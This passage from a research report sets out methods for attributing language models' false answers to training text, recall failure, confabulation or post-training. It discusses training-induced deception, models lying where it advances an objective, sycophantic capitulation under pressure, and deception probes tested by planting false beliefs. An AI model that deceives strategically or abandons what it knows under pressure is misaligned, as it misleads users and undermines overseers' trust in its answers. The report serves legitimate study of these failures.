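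The right answers are good evidence that the models had learned the facts, but they don't show where the wrong answers came from. Casademunt and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to training that suppresses what the models know. But Waight and colleagues found a good deal of state media in ordinary Chinese training text, and a base model that had learned from both state media and other sources might give both right and wrong answers. Asking the base model the same questions would show how much of the error post-training added.

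Researchers also have to pick the right base model. For OLMo 2 1B, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that the assistant's parameters closely resemble those of the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from mid-training, a late phase of training before post-training, but have almost no similarity to those of the main version of the released base model. Researchers who compared the assistant with that version would wrongly attribute some of the differences to post-training.

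Even the right comparison shows only that post-training introduced the falsehood. By definition, training-induced deception also requires some context in which the assistant treats the liver damage as real. If it denies the damage in every context, the company is deceiving its customers, but the model may simply hold a new false belief.

### Ranges for the 240 false answers

When data can't determine a single value, they can often narrow the range of possible values. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes this approach, called partial identification, in which researchers report every value consistent with the data and with the few assumptions they are willing to defend. In the invented example, the model gave 240 false answers in use, and it also gave 200 of them in response to neutral questions. The first four rows below cover only those 200 because the imagined search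 of the training text did not include the other 40.

| Component | False answers | What leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Copied falsehood | 40 to 90 | For 50 answers, the text contains both the falsehood and the truth |
| Corpus lies (part of the row above) | 0 to 90 | Nothing is known about the authors |
| Recall failure | 60 to 110 | The same 50 answers |
| Gap-filling confabulation | 50 | |
| Training or pressure | 40 to 80 | 40 can be shown without the base model, 80 with it |

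In the last row, evaluators without the base model can show only that 40 errors appeared under pressure. Post-training could have added none or all of the other 200, so 40 is a minimum rather than an estimate of the errors it added. Comparing against the base model shows that post-training added 40 more.

The upper ends add up to 330, excluding corpus lies, which the first row already includes. This exceeds the 240 false answers because 90 are counted twice. Fifty count both as copied falsehoods and as recall failures. Another 40 count once by what the training text contains and again by the stage at which the error appeared. These categories can overlap because a model can have both the true and false versions of a claim in its training text, answer correctly as a base model, and answer incorrectly after post-training.

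Epidemiologists have the same difficulty, because the shares of a disease attributed to different exposures can add up to more than 100%, as *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* points out. If a cancer required both smoking and asbestos exposure, avoiding either would have prevented it, so it counts toward both shares.

"Attributable" has two meanings here as well. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* cites a distinction between excess cases, which would not have happened without the exposure, and etiologic cases, in which the exposure played a part whether or not something else would have caused the disease anyway. Suppose a thousand pages repeat a myth. Deleting one would prevent no false answers, even if the model learned the myth partly from that page. Deletion experiments measure excess errors, so they can make each page look harmless even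 when the thousand pages together cause false answers.

*Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* (Lee, 2017) shows that a causal model can be impossible to identify and still yield useful limits if we assume that no causes are redundant. That assumption would be hard to defend for popular myths, where causes are usually redundant.

Outside records are a safer way to narrow a range. Suppose they cover 20 of the 40 answers for which the text contains only the falsehood, and trace 5 to lies and 15 to mistakes. The range for corpus lies then narrows from 0–90 answers to 5–75. We could conclude that a quarter of all copied falsehoods are lies only if the recorded cases were typical. They probably aren't, because journals and courts investigate some kinds of claim far more than others.

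All these figures are based on the assumption that a matching passage is the source of the answer. If some matches are coincidences, even the first range's lower bound of 40 is too high.

### What each component requires

The table is a new classification, like the earlier one for tests. "Needed" means that researchers can't separate the component without that kind of access. "Confirms" means that they can count likely cases without it but need it to establish the cause.

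| Component | Searchable text | Base model | Neutral questions | Internal activity | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied falsehood | Needed | Helps | Needed | No | Confirms |
| Corpus lie or corpus error (also needs records about authors) | Needed | No | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Needed | Helps | Needed | Helps | No |
| Gap-filling confabulation | Needed | Helps | Needed | Helps | No |
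| Errors added by post-training | No | Needed | Needed | Helps | Confirms |
| Contradicting a belief under pressure | No | No | Needed | Helps | No |
| Training-induced deception | No | Needed | Needed | Helps | Confirms |

A researcher with only a chat window can fully measure one component, contradiction under pressure. Researchers who lack access to the training text can sometimes make an assumption about it instead. Calderon and colleagues assumed that commercial models had been trained on Wikipedia, since developers are likely to use it, and tested the models' recall of facts taken from it.

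Internal activity alone is never enough to identify the source of an error. *HACK* (2025) calls false answers "dishonest" when they don't match the model's internal knowledge. Under this report's definitions, many of those answers would be recall failures.

### A joint study on an open model

Researchers could combine these kinds of access on a fully open model such as OLMo 3, which comes with its training text and checkpoints from successive stages of training. Each step below depends on an assumption that could be false.

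1. Draw 1,000 questions from those that people really ask, audit the answer key, and have people label enough replies to correct the judge's errors. This assumes that the sample resembles the questions to which the results will apply.
2. Put each question neutrally, in about ten wordings, to the checkpoint from which post-training started and to each later one. This assumes that any worked examples in the base model's prompt change the format of its answers and not their content.
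3. Repeat the questions under pressure at the same checkpoints. This assumes that the pressure changes what the model states and not what it treats as true.
4. Search the training text for each false answer and for its correction, including paraphrases. This assumes that a claim the search misses is absent. The search has to include text the model wrote during post-training, or the rewarded falsehoods that Atmakuru and Goyal studied would look like fresh inventions.
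5. Look for outside records about the authors of the copied falsehoods. This assumes that the records are right about what the authors believed.
6. Fit probes to statements that the model consistently gets right, then apply them to its mistakes and its pressured answers. This assumes that the probes work equally well across subjects and checkpoints.
7. Remove some of the matching text, train again and repeat the questions. This assumes that a model retrained on a practical scale behaves like the original.

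The sixth assumption has the most evidence against it. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on the small set of a model's neurons that best predicts hallucination. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.783 within one subject, such as law or finance, but 0.563, close to chance, on a different subject.

A probe's accuracy also changes as the model trains. According to *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the error of a truth probe on OLMo-3 7B fell from 0.286 early in training to 0.111 in the released base model, and post-training lowered it further. A probe could therefore appear to detect more knowledge at a later checkpoint partly because the probe itself had become more accurate.

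Researchers can check a probe by planting a false belief in the model and seeing whether the probe classifies statements of that belief as sincere. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that training a model on a false fact doesn't guarantee that the model believes it. Researchers would have to confirm that the model holds the planted belief with the same imperfect methods they use for any other belief.

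For the last step, a random split would save a lot of computing. Researchers could take the 90 false answers whose falsehood appears in the training text, remove the matching passages for a random 45, keep the rest, and train one new model. Suppose the new model still answered 30 of the 45 questions falsely where passages were removed, and 42 of the 45 where they were kept. Retraining alone would then account for about three changed answers per 45, so removal would have prevented about 12 errors in 45, or 27%. The margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, so a useful study would need more questions. The split also fails if removing one falsehood affects the answers to other questions.

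Krestnikov points out that scoring the new model by comparing the truth with one false version at a time favours the truth. If half the text on a question is right and the other half is spread evenly over ten different errors, a model that merely copies frequencies gives the truth a probability of 50% and each error 5%, so the truth scores higher in every comparison. The fair comparison is between the truth and all ten errors together, which also total 50%.

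### Studies that combine some of the steps

No study here carries out all seven steps, but several from 2025 and 2026 combine two or more. The most complete, *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), compares six open base models with their post-trained versions, probes both, and includes a training experiment. The models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Post-training made the answers worse by an average of 0.34 standard deviations, measured as the distance between the two kinds of text.

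Post-training had the opposite effect on a different task, judging whether statements with and without "not" were true. Probes could recover the right answer almost perfectly from every model, but several base models still answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers. In both tasks, post-training mainly changed how the models used information they already represented.

In the training experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to otherwise identical training data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed on chat messages. Training on only correct labels can therefore add errors on other kinds of text, so an error that appears in post-training wasn't necessarily rewarded. But the authorship task puts all the necessary information in the prompt, so its results may not apply to facts that a model has to recall.

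In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) combined user pressure with comparison across training stages, and read internal activity for some of the models. They followed 741 checkpoints from 30 series of open models. In each test, they wrote the assistant's first answer themselves, had a user dispute it, and measured how much more often the model abandoned the answer than after a neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, this excess rose from 0.24 to 0.59 during mid-training, when the developers introduced instruction-style data. In most series, the models already showed this excess before post-training, which then raised or lowered the average, typically by about 0.11.

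Knowing which questions a base model gave way on did little to predict which ones the final model would give way on. For six assistants, it removed at most 15% of the prediction error that remained after accounting for answers given without pressure, while the same information from a checkpoint late in the model's post-training removed 85 to 98%. Two models with the same average can therefore give way on different questions, so comparing averages before and after post-training would miss most of what changed. Most of the tests concerned moral judgments. Huang and Cai planted both right and wrong answers, so giving way sometimes meant correcting an error.

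This finding also weakens the base-model comparison. If developers put instruction-style data into mid-training, the base model already shows some effects of teaching a model to be an assistant, and the comparison assigns them to the wrong stage.

*H-Neurons* (2025) gives further evidence that errors start before post-training. Classifiers that predicted hallucination from the neurons of post-trained assistants also worked on their base models, and post-training had barely changed those neurons. Such classifiers transfer badly between subjects, so the result supports an early origin only for the kinds of question the study used.

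A study can also combine a text search with checkpoints. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) does both for several OLMo models, retrieving influential training examples from before and during post-training. It uses them to explain how confident a model claims to be, but the same design could trace a model's false answers to training examples.

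### Is the split worth its cost?

A wrong dose harms a patient in the same way whether the model took the figure from a dishonest website, recalled it incorrectly or guessed. One could argue that developers should therefore count false answers, weight them by the harm they do, and spend money on remedies that work whatever the cause. Web search is an obvious candidate. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes tests in which a smaller model with search did substantially better on short factual questions than a larger model without it.

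The same developers nevertheless wanted to know why their model failed. They compared its answers with and without search to see whether the training text lacked the facts or the model had failed to learn them. The findings led them to treat factual web pages as a separate part of the training text, a decision they could not have based on an overall error rate.

How well general remedies work also depends on the source of the error. Ravichander and colleagues expect search to help with obscure facts unless the searched collection lacks the answer, in which case a model that expresses doubt would do better. Neither search nor expressing doubt helps much when the model is sure of a myth that the web repeats. For outdated or corrected documents, a label may be enough. When Gracia showed models the original and corrected passages side by side, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, and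 93% of the time when dates and a note marking the correction were added. Nobody has tested whether such labels work in training data. The uncertainty-based methods that Kim and colleagues tested worked far better on recall errors than on confabulations, where outside knowledge helped more.

The claim that users are harmed alike is also weaker for deception than for other errors. Suppose a new model cuts its ordinary mistakes from 200 to 100 and increases its lies from 5 to 10. Its total falls from 205 to 110. But if the model lies when lying advances some objective, those ten lies may be concentrated where the stakes are highest, and a weighting based on past harm would not account for that.

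The objection is strongest against the distinction between corpus lies and corpus errors. Removing a false page has the same effect on the model whether the page's author was lying or mistaken. Intent matters mainly for predicting whether more false pages will follow, since a propagandist whose pages are filtered out can publish more under another name, while someone who misread a trial has no reason to.

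The components differ just as much in cost. Asking four checkpoints 1,000 questions in ten wordings, with and without pressure, takes 80,000 answers, which a developer could afford for every release. Retraining and research into authors are realistic only as occasional studies on open models. One such study could still guide a lot of spending. If removing matching text prevented few false answers, developers would have good reason to spend less on cleaning the text and more on recall and abstention.
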